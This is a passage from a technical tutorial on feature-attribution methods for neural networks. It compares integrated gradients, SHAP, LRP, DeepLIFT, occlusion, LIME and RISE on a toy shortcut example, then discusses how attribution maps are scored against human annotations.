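The two methods agree here because f is symmetric in its inputs. If the weights were 20 and 2 instead of 2 and 2, the network would still output 0 at (0,0) and 1 at the other three combinations, so the Shapley values would stay at (0.5,0.5). Integrated gradients would change to about (0.91,0.09), because the object would now cause most of the rise in output along the straight line. For someone who cares only about whole objects and whole backgrounds, the Shapley answer seems better. The difference also matters for training, because a loss that penalizes the background's integrated gradient could lower it from 0.5 to about 0.09 while the network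 still outputs 1 for a background alone.

Other cases favour integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the product x1¹⁰⁰ · x2 with both inputs equal to 2 and a baseline of zero. Shapley values split the result equally, while integrated gradients divide it 100 to 1, in proportion to how many times each input appears as a factor. For min(x1, x2) at (1,3), integrated gradients assign all the credit to x1, while Shapley values give each input half. The 2017 paper calls the choice between these two answers "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

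An exact Shapley value needs the score for every subset of the inputs, and even 30 inputs have about a billion subsets. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, a family of approximations, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP defines v(S) as the average score over the data, given the known values in S, rather than setting missing inputs to a baseline value. The paper also proves that, once v is fixed, only Shapley values satisfy three properties. The attributions must add up to the score, missing inputs must get zero attribution, and if a model changes so that an input's contribution grows or stays the same in every combination, that input's attribution must not fall.

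Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose version, runs the model on a sample of combinations and fits a linear function to the scores by weighted regression. A combination with s of the n inputs present has the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n,s) · s · (n − s) ]

where C(n,s) is the number of combinations of that size. With these weights the fitted coefficients estimate the Shapley values. Combinations with almost everything present or almost everything absent count most.

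Averages "given the known values" are hard to compute, so the usual shortcut is to assume that the inputs are independent and fill in missing ones at random from the data. This can change the answer a great deal. In the two-input example, suppose half the training data is (1,1) and half is (0,0), so the average score is 0.5. The object is then present whenever the background is, so knowing that the background is present raises the conditional average to 1, even for the object-only network, which ignores the background. SHAP with true conditional averages therefore gives (0.25,0.25) for f, for the object-only network and for the background-only network.

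With the independence assumption, the three networks get attributions of (0.125, 0.125), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). The attributions now differ because the method runs the networks on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in training. The 2017 paper on integrated gradients raises the concern that such unfamiliar combinations could produce artefacts. This concern is reasonable for large image networks, but these inputs are also the most informative ones for finding a shortcut.

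### Carrying relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divides the score one layer at a time. It starts at the output and hands each unit's relevance down to the units below, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit with relevance 6 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, they get 4.5 and 1.5. The basic rule, known as the ε rule, is

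Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) ] · Rⱼ

where aᵢwᵢⱼ is what unit i sends to unit j, zⱼ is the total that j receives, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A ReLU passes its relevance down unchanged.

At (1,1), the score of f is 3.5 − 2.5 = 1, so the two units get relevances of 3.5 and −2.5. The first unit's total is 2 + 2 − 0.5, so each input gets 2 and the constant gets −0.5. The second unit's total is 2 + 2 − 1.5, but its relevance is negative, so each input gets −2 and the constant gets +1.5. The object and the background therefore each get 0 overall, and the constants inside the network get the whole score of 1.

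In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) count relevance assigned to constants as preserved, because a constant can be treated as an extra unit. The total relevance then still adds up to the output, but the map of f is as blank as the gradient map. This is expected because, as Shrikumar and colleagues note, the original rules are equivalent to gradient times input, up to a scaling factor, if ε is ignored.

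DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues propose, avoids the problem by passing back differences from a baseline run. With baseline (0,0), the first unit's input rises by 4, from −0.5 to 3.5, and its output rises by 3.5. The ratio, 3.5/4 = 0.875, is the unit's multiplier, and it takes the place of the gradient. The second unit's input also rises by 4 and its output by 2.5, so its multiplier is 0.625. Each input reaches both units with a weight of 2, and the output subtracts the second unit from the first:

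2 × 0.875 − 2 × 0.625 = 0.5

The attributions are (0.5,0.5). The constants get zero attribution because they are the same in both runs. DeepLIFT needs one backward pass, compared with 20 or more for integrated gradients.

The price is implementation invariance. The 2017 paper gives two networks with the same output for every input:

ReLU( ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2) )  and  ReLU( ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2) )

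Both networks output 1 at (3,1) and 0 at the baseline (0,0). In the first network, the outer unit's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 0.5 and the attributions are (1.5,−0.5). In the second network, the unit ReLU(x1 − 1) has a multiplier of 2/3 and the outer unit has a multiplier of 1, so the attributions are (2,−1). Integrated gradients give (1.5,−0.5) for both. Gradients obey the chain rule, so integrated gradients depend only on the overall function. Multipliers are average slopes over a large step, which don't combine in this way when several inputs meet in a unit, so the attributions depend on where the network subtracts the 1.

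How much these differences matter depends on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used each method to choose which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation was rare in that network. They also simulated DNA sequences in which one label required two short patterns to appear together. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the rule above sometimes gave no positive credit to one of the patterns. A second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, corrected this by treating positive and negative contributions separately, with a small Shapley calculation inside each unit.

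Shrikumar and colleagues also warn against dividing a probability among the inputs, and instead divide the raw score that goes into the sigmoid. Suppose the output is the sigmoid of x1 + x2 and both inputs are zero at the baseline. At (50,0), x1 gets 0.5. At (100,100) it gets only 0.25, although its own value has doubled, because two inputs now share a probability that can't go above 1.

### Choosing the baseline

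Every number so far depends on the baseline. If the baseline is (0,1), a background without an object, the total to divide for f is f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 0, and integrated gradients, Shapley values and DeepLIFT all give (0,0). These values are correct, but they now measure what the object adds once the background is there.

| Attribution at (1,1) | f | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
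| Input gradient | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| LRP, ε rule | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley values or DeepLIFT, baseline (0,0) | (0.5,0.5) | (1,0) | (0,1) |
| The same three methods, baseline (0,1) | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,0) |
| SHAP, conditional averages | (0.25,0.25) | (0.25,0.25) | (0.25,0.25) |
| SHAP, independent inputs | (0.125,0.125) | (0.5,0) | (0,0.5) |

For training on attributions, the third row is better than the first. A penalty on the background's attribution is 0.5 for f, 0 for the object-only network and 1 for the background-only network, so it correctly favours the object-only network. With baseline (0,1), the same penalty is zero for every network because the background equals its baseline value.

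The same thing happens to dark objects in photographs. In an example from Lundstrom and colleagues, a blackbird's body gets no attribution against a black baseline, even if the network relies on it, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel. One remedy is to average the results for a black and a white baseline. Another is expected gradients, which averages over baselines drawn from the training data. For f, averaging over the two training inputs gives (0.25,0.25), and the attributions now sum to the score minus the average score of the baselines. Deep SHAP similarly averages DeepLIFT over several baselines, according to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023).

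*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) recommends a baseline with no signal and a score near zero, but more than one baseline can fit this description. In the two-input network, the baseline (0,0.25), a very faint background, also has a score of 0, but using it changes the integrated gradients from (0.5,0.5) to about (0.57,0.43). Wang and colleagues point out that a zero in a table often means something specific, such as no income, and is a poor stand-in for "unknown". For text, the 2017 paper uses a vector of zeros, although no word has that vector.

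Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" This helps when the user can answer the question. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because a typical user has no correct attribution map to tune the baseline against.

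### Relevance propagation through attention

The ε rule suits layers that add up inputs with fixed weights, but the attention layers in a transformer compute their weights from the input. For each token, an attention layer takes a weighted average of vectors called values, one per token. It gets the weights by comparing the token's query vector with every token's key vector and applying a softmax. The layer therefore multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and there is no obvious way to split the credit between them. Normalisation layers raise a similar problem because they divide by the standard deviation of a token's numbers.

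*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) extended LRP to a translation transformer, but Achtibat and colleagues report that early extensions of this kind could become numerically unstable. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalisation as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers were unreliable. It therefore treated the attention weights and the standard deviations used in normalisation as constants. All the relevance then goes to the values, and none to the queries and keys that determined which tokens the network attended to.

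AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, gives half to each side. Suppose an attention weight of 0.8 multiplies a value of 5, and the product, 4, has a relevance of 4. The older rule gives all 4 to the value. AttnLRP gives 2 to the value and 2 to the attention weight, and carries the second half back through the softmax to the queries and keys with the rule

Rᵢ = xᵢ · (R′ᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

where xᵢ are the softmax's inputs, sᵢ its outputs and R′ᵢ the relevances that arrive from above. For inputs (2,0) the outputs are about (0.88,0.12). If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, only 0.24 gets through. Achtibat and colleagues assign the rest to a hidden constant, because a softmax gives positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero.

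Like DeepLIFT, the equal split can give an input different relevance depending on how the network computes the same function. If a network computes a·b·c as (a·b)·c, c gets half the relevance, but if it computes a·(b·c), c gets a quarter.

Arras and colleagues prove that LRP and AttnLRP reduce to gradient times input with a few altered gradients. For a product a·b in AttnLRP, the software keeps the value but passes back only half of the gradient. The method then needs only one forward and one backward pass, and in their tests it ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as an earlier AttnLRP toolbox. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same technique to explain time-series forecasts. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead runs LRP on the graph of operations that the software records for ordinary backpropagation, so that it can work with any architecture.

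These methods may still leave out part of the input, such as the position of each token in a transformer. According to *Revisiting LRP* (2025), earlier versions of LRP ignored this information, so the relevances did not add up to the score.

### Attributions for tokens in language models

In a language model, a token is a word or part of one, represented by a vector. LRP and gradient times input give an attribution to each number in that vector, and the token's attribution is their sum. Researchers often explain the difference between the raw scores of two possible next words, such as the score for "is" minus the score for "are", to find out why the model scored one higher.

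Arras and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 examples in which a model has to choose a singular or plural verb. They counted how often the verb's subject was among the two tokens with the highest attributions:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| ALTI-Logit | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Gradient times input | 0.26 | 0.37 |
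| Random numbers | 0.28 | 0.24 |

ALTI-Logit also divides the raw score, but it does not trace contributions back through the network's feed-forward blocks. The methods that divide the score did much better than gradient times input, which scored barely above chance on one model and below chance on the other. No method was best on both models, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. The test assumes that a model that picks the right verb does so because of the subject, so a faithful map would look wrong if the model had used some other cue.

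Several methods from 2026 combine importance as a share of the output with other meanings of importance. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* combines second derivatives, the change in the model's predictions after masking a token, and the influence of tokens on one another across layers. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* measures how much less likely the model's response would be if one prompt token could be anything in the vocabulary. SHAP similarly treats a missing input as unknown. For conversations with several turns, *Tokengeist* applies a single-turn attribution method repeatedly, because a reply may depend on an earlier reply that itself depended on something further back.

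Token attributions also serve as a training signal, without any human marking. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reward model, a network that scores the steps of another model's answer. It estimates how much each token contributed to the reward, so that reinforcement learning can encourage the tokens that contributed most. The estimate multiplies the gradient of the reward by the difference between the token's vector and that of a meaningless token. This takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas replacing each token with the meaningless one and rerunning the reward model would take as many passes as there are tokens.

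This method is gradient times input with a baseline, so the token rewards need not add up to the total reward. It can also saturate, so if either of two tokens is enough to earn the full reward, both may get a token reward of zero.

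## Importance as the effect of removing or keeping parts of the input

The most direct way to test whether a network relies on part of its input is to remove that part and run the network again. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms. If the network still predicts "dog" after someone covers the owner, the owner was not necessary for that prediction. The opposite experiment is to cover everything except the owner.

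On this third view, a part of the input matters if the prediction changes when that part is removed, or stays the same when only that part is kept. Anyone can check such a claim by running the network on the altered input. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, add that people ordinarily look for causes in this way, by comparing two cases that differ only in whether one factor is present. The philosopher John Stuart Mill called this the method of difference. Removal also needs no gradients, so it works on models whose internals are hidden.

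Covert and colleagues fit 26 methods into one scheme with three choices: how to remove a part of the input, which model output to measure, and how to turn the results into one number per part. Shapley values also fit this scheme because they compare the model's scores when different sets of inputs are present. This view of importance therefore overlaps with the previous one.

### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. One photograph showed a Pomeranian dog and a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". The attribution of part i is the drop in score:

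aᵢ = F(x) − F(x without part i)

Each position of the square takes one run of the network. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a square 64 pixels wide and moved it 8 pixels at a time, which gives 21 × 21 = 441 positions on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The size of the square affects the map. Selvaraju and colleagues tried six widths from 10 to 90 pixels and found 35 a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

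Occlusion's weakness is that it removes one part at a time. In the two-input network f at (1,1), removing x1 leaves (0,1) and removing x2 leaves (1,0), and the score stays at 1 in both cases. The occlusion map is therefore (0,0), although the two inputs together account for the whole score, because removing both drops it to 0. A photograph of two cows can produce the same result, because covering either cow leaves the other for the network to recognise.

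The zeros are correct in the sense that f needs neither input as long as the other is present. Keeping only x1 or only x2 still gives a score of 1, so each is sufficient alone. In a network that outputs 1 only when both inputs are present, removing either input lowers the score to 0, so neither is sufficient alone. With more than two parts, a full answer requires testing combinations of parts, and an image with 49 regions has about 560 trillion combinations. The remaining methods sample these combinations or search through them.

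### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple linear function to the results of many random removals. For an image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels.
2. Make many copies with random sets of superpixels greyed out, and run the network on each copy.
3. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
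4. Find the linear function g = Σ wᵢz′ᵢ that minimises Σ π(z)·(F(z) − g(z′))², where z′ᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is grey. Only a fixed number of superpixels may have nonzero weights.

The weights wᵢ are the attributions. Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression, with the weight of each perturbed copy of the input chosen so that the wᵢ estimate Shapley values.

For f, LIME has only four copies to fit. Suppose that each missing input multiplies a copy's weight by k, and that the linear function may include a constant. Both attributions then equal k/(1 + k). At k = 1 all copies count equally and the map is (0.5, 0.5), which matches the Shapley values. At k = 0.1 the neighbourhood is narrower and the map is about (0.09, 0.09), close to the result from occlusion, because the fit depends mostly on the copies with at most one input missing, and f equals 1 on all of these.

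Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear function will be faithful if the network is strongly nonlinear even close to the image. Superpixels also cannot express a property of the whole picture, such as a sepia tone that leads a network to answer "retro". LIME's random sampling makes its explanations uncertain, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty. Ross and colleagues point out that in a long document, a fixed number of samples may never remove some of the words.

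### RISE

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, skips the linear fit. The importance of a pixel is the network's average score over the random masks that leave that pixel visible:

S(pixel) = 1/(p·N) · Σ F(image × maskᵢ) · maskᵢ(pixel)

Here N is the number of masks and p is the probability that a mask keeps a given pixel, which was one half in the RISE experiments. RISE draws each mask on a 7 by 7 grid, enlarges it with soft edges and shifts it by a random amount. Hiding pixels independently would instead create an enormous number of possible masks, and such scattered changes can alter a network's score erratically. The maps used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another.

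In a photograph of several sheep, a network also detected a cow. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE with 4,000 masks as a control, because its procedure is the same for every kind of network.

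Because RISE averages over masks, a region's score includes the effect of whatever else was visible at the same time. The object-only network's output doesn't depend on the background. But at p = 0.5, half of the masks that show the background also show the object, so RISE gives the background a score of 0.5 and the object a score of 1. In general, the background's score is p, so at p = 0.9 it is 0.9.

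In *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) calls this saliency misattribution and demonstrates it on a picture of a dog and a cat. As p rose, a corner with neither animal gained importance for "dog". The area with the cat did not, because the softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1, so a visible cat lowers the probability of "dog".

The background's 0.5 in the example is the exact average over all possible masks, so adding masks will not remove it. Sakowicz expects the effect to shrink as the number of masks grows, which is true of chance differences between the scores of irrelevant regions. The background's score does little harm to someone looking at the map, since the object still ranks first. In training, however, a loss on all importance outside the object would penalise even a network that ignores the background. Subtracting the average score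 over the masks that hide the region fixes this in the example, giving (1,0) for the object-only network and (0.5,0.5) for f.

### Subset-selection attribution

Instead of averaging over random combinations, one can search for a small set of regions that carries the prediction. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, write the goal of such a search in its simplest form. For a set S of regions,

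G(S) = p(class | only S kept) + [1 − p(class | S removed)]

The first term is high if keeping S preserves the class, and the second is high if removing S lowers the class's probability. A greedy search first picks the single region with the highest G, then repeatedly adds the remaining region that gives the highest G when combined with those already picked. It ranks the regions in the order it picks them.

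If we treat the output of f at (1,1) as the probability, the empty set has G = 0, either input alone has G = 1 + (1 − 1) = 1, and both together have G = 1 + (1 − 0) = 2. The search picks one input at random and gains 1, because that input alone preserves the answer. Adding the second input gains another 1, because removing both makes the answer disappear. Both inputs therefore get credit, whereas occlusion gives them none. For the object-only network, adding the object gains 2, and then adding the background gains nothing.

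The total G takes the same values, 0, 1, 1 and 2, whether the network needs both inputs or either one is enough. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the two terms separately.

*Less is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach with two further terms, one favouring confident predictions and the other favouring regions unlike those already chosen. The paper argued that the whole function is submodular, meaning that adding a region to a small set raises the value at least as much as adding it to a larger set that includes the small one. This would guarantee that a greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value, but the proof assumed that every added region contributes to the explanation.

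Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in a follow-up also called *Less is More*, no longer assume submodularity. Two regions can be worth more together than apart, and a distracting region can lower the total. Without the guarantee, the evidence for the search is experimental and comes mainly from its deletion and insertion scores. These test faithfulness by removing or restoring regions in the order of the map, which closely resembles what the search already optimises.

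Ranking 49 regions requires testing 1,225 candidate sets (49 + 48 + … + 1), with up to 2,500 runs of the network. The 2025 version also fills the ranking from the bottom with regions that scored poorly in the same round, which reduces the count to 805 candidate sets and at most 1,660 runs.

### What to put in place of a removed part

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so researchers replace the removed part of an image with black, grey, noise or a blurred copy. The change in the network's output then reflects both the replacement and the loss of the original pixels.

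Jain and colleagues tested how blacking out square patches of an image affects ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. Even hiding the least important patches first quickly changed its predictions. Over many images with half the patches missing, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze" and "carton". A drop in score after occlusion can therefore mean that the hidden part mattered or that the altered image looked unnatural.

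The fill colour also affects the attribution maps. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, the top-ranked regions for any two colours agreed little more than randomly chosen regions would. Blacking out LIME's top-ranked regions changed the network's predictions about as fast as blacking out random ones.

Blurring avoids hard edges, but Petsiuk and colleagues note that a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred region from its surroundings. They also warn that restoring an oval region of pixels onto a plain canvas may lead the network to classify the image as a balloon.

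Vision transformers are a cleaner solution because they can run with some patch tokens missing. When Jain and colleagues dropped tokens instead of painting over patches, the network often kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image gone. They also retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches removed, which greatly reduced the problem. The resulting map explains the retrained network rather than the original, but this matters less to someone who plans to change the network anyway.

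Covert and colleagues favour averaging over the values that the missing part could plausibly have, given the rest of the input. They argue that only this choice is consistent with the axioms of probability. It keeps the inputs realistic but can hide a shortcut. For example, SHAP with conditional averages gave identical maps for f, the object-only network and the background-only network. Telling the three networks apart requires running them on the unfamiliar inputs (1,0) or (0,1).

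### The three views on the same example

The table gives each network's result at (1,1), using zero both as the baseline and to replace removed inputs. The LIME row weights all copies equally, and the RISE row uses p = 0.5.

| Method | Question | f | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | How does the score respond to a tiny change? | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values | How much of the score belongs to each input, compared with the baseline? | (0.5,0.5) | (1,0) | (0,1) |
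| Occlusion | How far does the score fall without this input? | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) |
| Keeping one input | What is the score with this input alone? | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) |
| LIME | Which linear function best fits the score under random removals? | (0.5,0.5) | (1,0) | (0,1) |
| RISE | What is the average score when this input is visible? | (1,1) | (1,0.5) | (0.5,1) |

These results are all correct, but they measure different effects. Two of them matter for judging the shortcut in f: occlusion shows that f doesn't need the background, and keeping only the background shows that the background alone would fool it. A loss on the background's occlusion value would be zero for f, so it would not favor the object-only network. A loss on the score of the background alone would be 1 for f and 0 for the object-only network. Using that loss amounts to adding the input (0,1) to the training data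 with the label 0.

### Running time

| Method | Runs of the network for one map |
|---|---|
| Input gradient | one forward and one backward |
| Occlusion, 64-pixel square in steps of 8 | 441, plus one for the original image |
| LIME, as Petsiuk and colleagues ran it | 1,000 |
| Subset selection, 49 regions | up to 1,660 or 2,500 |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 |

In 2017, Ross and colleagues timed LIME against the input gradient on a laptop. On Decoy MNIST, a version of the MNIST digits with a grey corner patch whose shade gives away the digit in the training images, LIME took 1.54 seconds per explanation and the gradient took 0.000045 seconds. The gradient was about 34,000 times faster. They offered these figures only to give a sense of scale, and hardware has improved a great deal since, but LIME still has to run the network many times for each explanation.

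A second and a half is fast enough for inspecting a single prediction, but training requires a map for every image, and each update to the weights makes the earlier maps out of date. At the 2017 speeds, explaining 60,000 digits once would take about 26 hours with LIME and under 3 seconds with gradients, and training usually goes through the data many times. Gradient descent also requires computing how the map depends on the weights, which means backpropagating through the runs that produced it.

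In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen and colleagues reduce the computation needed for subset selection in image classifiers by computing maps only at every tenth training step. They divide each image into 50 regions, select at most 10, and stop early once the selected regions alone give the class a probability above 0.8. They also treat the ranking as fixed and backpropagate only through the scores of the chosen sets. Even so, a plain greedy search for 10 of 50 regions can require scoring 455 candidate sets, or 910 runs of the network for one image.

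## How attribution maps are scored against regions that people mark

Agreement between attribution maps and annotation masks measures only plausibility, but researchers also use it to rank attribution methods. They score each map against its mask and report the average score over a set of images or texts.

The average depends on what the annotators marked, and on how the researcher reduces a map and a mask to one number.

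### What each kind of marking records

A box or an outline records where an object is, not how the annotator recognised it. A person can identify a cow from its head alone, but an outline covers the whole animal, and a box also includes some of the surrounding grass.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, had radiologists outline ten kinds of finding. They point out that radiologists use some discretion about where a finding ends and may have learned different conventions in different places, whereas most people would outline a cat or a stop sign in much the same way.

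Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, came closer to recording the evidence people use to answer a question about a photograph. Online workers saw the question and a blurred photograph, and sharpened the parts they needed by rubbing them with the mouse. How much they sharpened could depend on whether they already knew the answer. Asked how many players were visible, a worker who didn't know might uncover two, answer "two" and leave a third blurred, while workers who knew the answer kept going until they found all three.

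To compare the instructions, a second group answered the questions from the partly sharpened photographs. They were right 75.2% of the time when the first group hadn't known the answer, 78.7% when it had, and 80.0% with the original photographs. The maps from informed workers therefore contain nearly enough to answer the questions, but not everything relevant. Workers were paid per task, so they had a reason to sharpen as little as possible.

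Eye trackers record where the eyes rest, for how long and in what order. *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data*, combines radiologists' gaze on chest X-rays with their dictated reports and the ellipses they drew around abnormalities. Gaze data also include places where the radiologist looked and found nothing, which an outline of the disease leaves out. Those places can matter because diagnosis includes ruling things out.

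For text, people highlight words or sentences. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put seven such datasets into one format. The highlights are usually enough to justify the answer, but they are often incomplete, because an annotator may stop after finding one sentence that justifies it. For some datasets, DeYoung and colleagues collected complete highlights on part of the test data. The annotation rules also affect which words are highlighted. In e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, annotators had to highlight words in both sentences if the two contradicted each other, but could highlight words only in the second if the two were unrelated.

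### The scores

Let A be the attribution map, A⁺ its positive part (negative values set to 0), and M the annotation mask, with 1 for each relevant cell and 0 elsewhere.

The pointing game looks only at the highest value in the map. If it lies inside the mask, the map scores a hit, and over many images

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game and averaged accuracy over object categories. It widened each marked region by 15 pixels to allow a fair comparison between class activation maps only 7 cells across and finer maps.

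Energy share counts all the positive attribution:

energy share = Σᵢ MᵢA⁺ᵢ / Σᵢ A⁺ᵢ

*Score-CAM* (2019) proposed it as an extension of the pointing game, hence its usual name, the energy-based pointing game or EPG.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares areas. The researcher picks a threshold t and keeps the set B of cells whose attribution is at least t. Then

IoU = |B ∩ M| / |B ∪ M|

The threshold t has no natural value, so Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, choose it using images set aside for that purpose. They prefer energy share because it keeps the differences in importance that a threshold discards, and because gradient descent can optimise it directly, so they can also use it as a training loss.

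Rank correlation suits markings that are themselves graded, such as gaze or sharpened regions. Sort the n cells of each map by importance and let dᵢ be the difference between a cell's two ranks. Without ties, the usual formula is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation between two maps is 1 if they rank their cells in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed, and about 0 if the maps are unrelated. Das and colleagues chose a rank-based score because simple rescaling can make a map more peaked or more diffuse without changing the order of its cells.

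For text, let S be the set of words that a method selects and M the set that a person marks. Precision, P = |S ∩ M| / |S|, is the fraction of selected words that the person also marked. Recall, R = |S ∩ M| / |M|, is the fraction of marked words that the method also selected. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R). If a method selects five words, a person marks four, and three are in both sets, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67. When a method scores every word instead of selecting some, DeYoung and colleagues compute precision and recall at every cut-off and report the area under the precision-recall curve.

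### Two maps that change places

Suppose the relevant object fills the top left quarter of a 4 by 4 grid. In the two maps below, bold numbers are inside the annotation mask.

| Row | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **8 0** 0 0 | **3 3** 4 1 |
| 2 | **0 0** 0 0 | **3 3** 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 2 | 1 0 0 0 |

The peak of map A is inside the mask, and the peak of map B is just outside it. Map A has 8 of its 10 units of attribution inside the mask, and map B has 12 of its 24. Thresholding each map at half its peak leaves one cell in map A, which covers a quarter of the mask, so its IoU is 1/4. It leaves five cells in map B, four of them in the mask, so its IoU is 4/5.

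| Score | Map A | Map B | All cells equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | miss | hit with probability 0.25 |
| Energy share | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| IoU, threshold at 50% of the peak | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| IoU, threshold at 80% of the peak | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Map A scores higher on the pointing game and energy share, and map B scores higher on IoU at thresholds below 80%. Which map is better depends on the network. If the network recognises the object from one part, map A could be exactly right, and its IoU is low because the network doesn't use the rest of the object.

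The last column is a useful reference because a map that gives every cell the same value has an energy share and an IoU equal to the fraction of the image inside the mask. Every method therefore scores well on large objects. *Score-CAM* left out images where the object fills more than half the picture.

Published methods also rank differently on different tests. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* proposed a method in two versions, one of which subtracts, for example, the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant". With the GoogLeNet network, subtraction raised pointing accuracy on a standard set of photographs from 79.3% to 85.1%, the best result in the comparison. But in a test of drawing boxes around ImageNet objects, subtraction raised the failure rate from 38.7% to 57.0% of images.

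*G-CAME* (2023), a paper on networks that locate objects, reports that the method D-RISE put its highest value inside the right box 86% of the time, but only 18.4% of its energy (the map's total value) fell there. D-RISE adapts RISE, which gives even irrelevant regions a positive score. For example, if one cell holds the object and 15 hold irrelevant background, RISE with half the cells visible gives the object 1 and each background cell 0.5. The object then has the highest value but only 1/8.5, or about 12%, of the energy.

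Reporting a single score hides all this. Saporta and colleagues recommend reporting both IoU and the pointing game for medical images. *Saliency-Bench*, a collection of eight annotated image datasets ranging from pets to cancer scans, reports both for every dataset.

### Photographs and the centre of the image

Photographers tend to put things in the middle, so always pointing at the centre of the image, whatever it shows, scored 69.5% on the photographs used for the pointing game. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored slightly lower on one network, at 68.1%. The input gradient scored 78.6%. On harder images, where the objects were small and other objects were present, the gradient's lead was wider, with 59.8% against 42.6% for the centre.

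Das and colleagues found a stronger version of this problem when they compared people with networks that answer questions about images. They correlated the networks' attention maps, which show how much weight a network gives to each image region, with the regions that people had sharpened.

| Compared with human maps | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Another person | 0.623 |
| A model of where people look when no question is asked | 0.497 |
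| A fixed map of the image centre | 0.458 |
| The best question-answering network | 0.264 |
| Random maps | 0.000 |

The score of 0.623 between two people is a reasonable ceiling, because we can hardly expect a network to match one person better than another person does. The best network scores far below both this ceiling and a map that is the same for every photograph.

To remove the effect of the centre, Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that did not correlate positively with it. On these maps, the best network scored 0.114 and the model of where people look scored −0.063. So the network's attention contains some information about the question, but very little of it matches what people uncovered. These networks are from 2015 and 2016, and attention maps are only one kind of evidence about what a network uses, but a centre baseline is still needed.

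### Radiologists and chest X-rays

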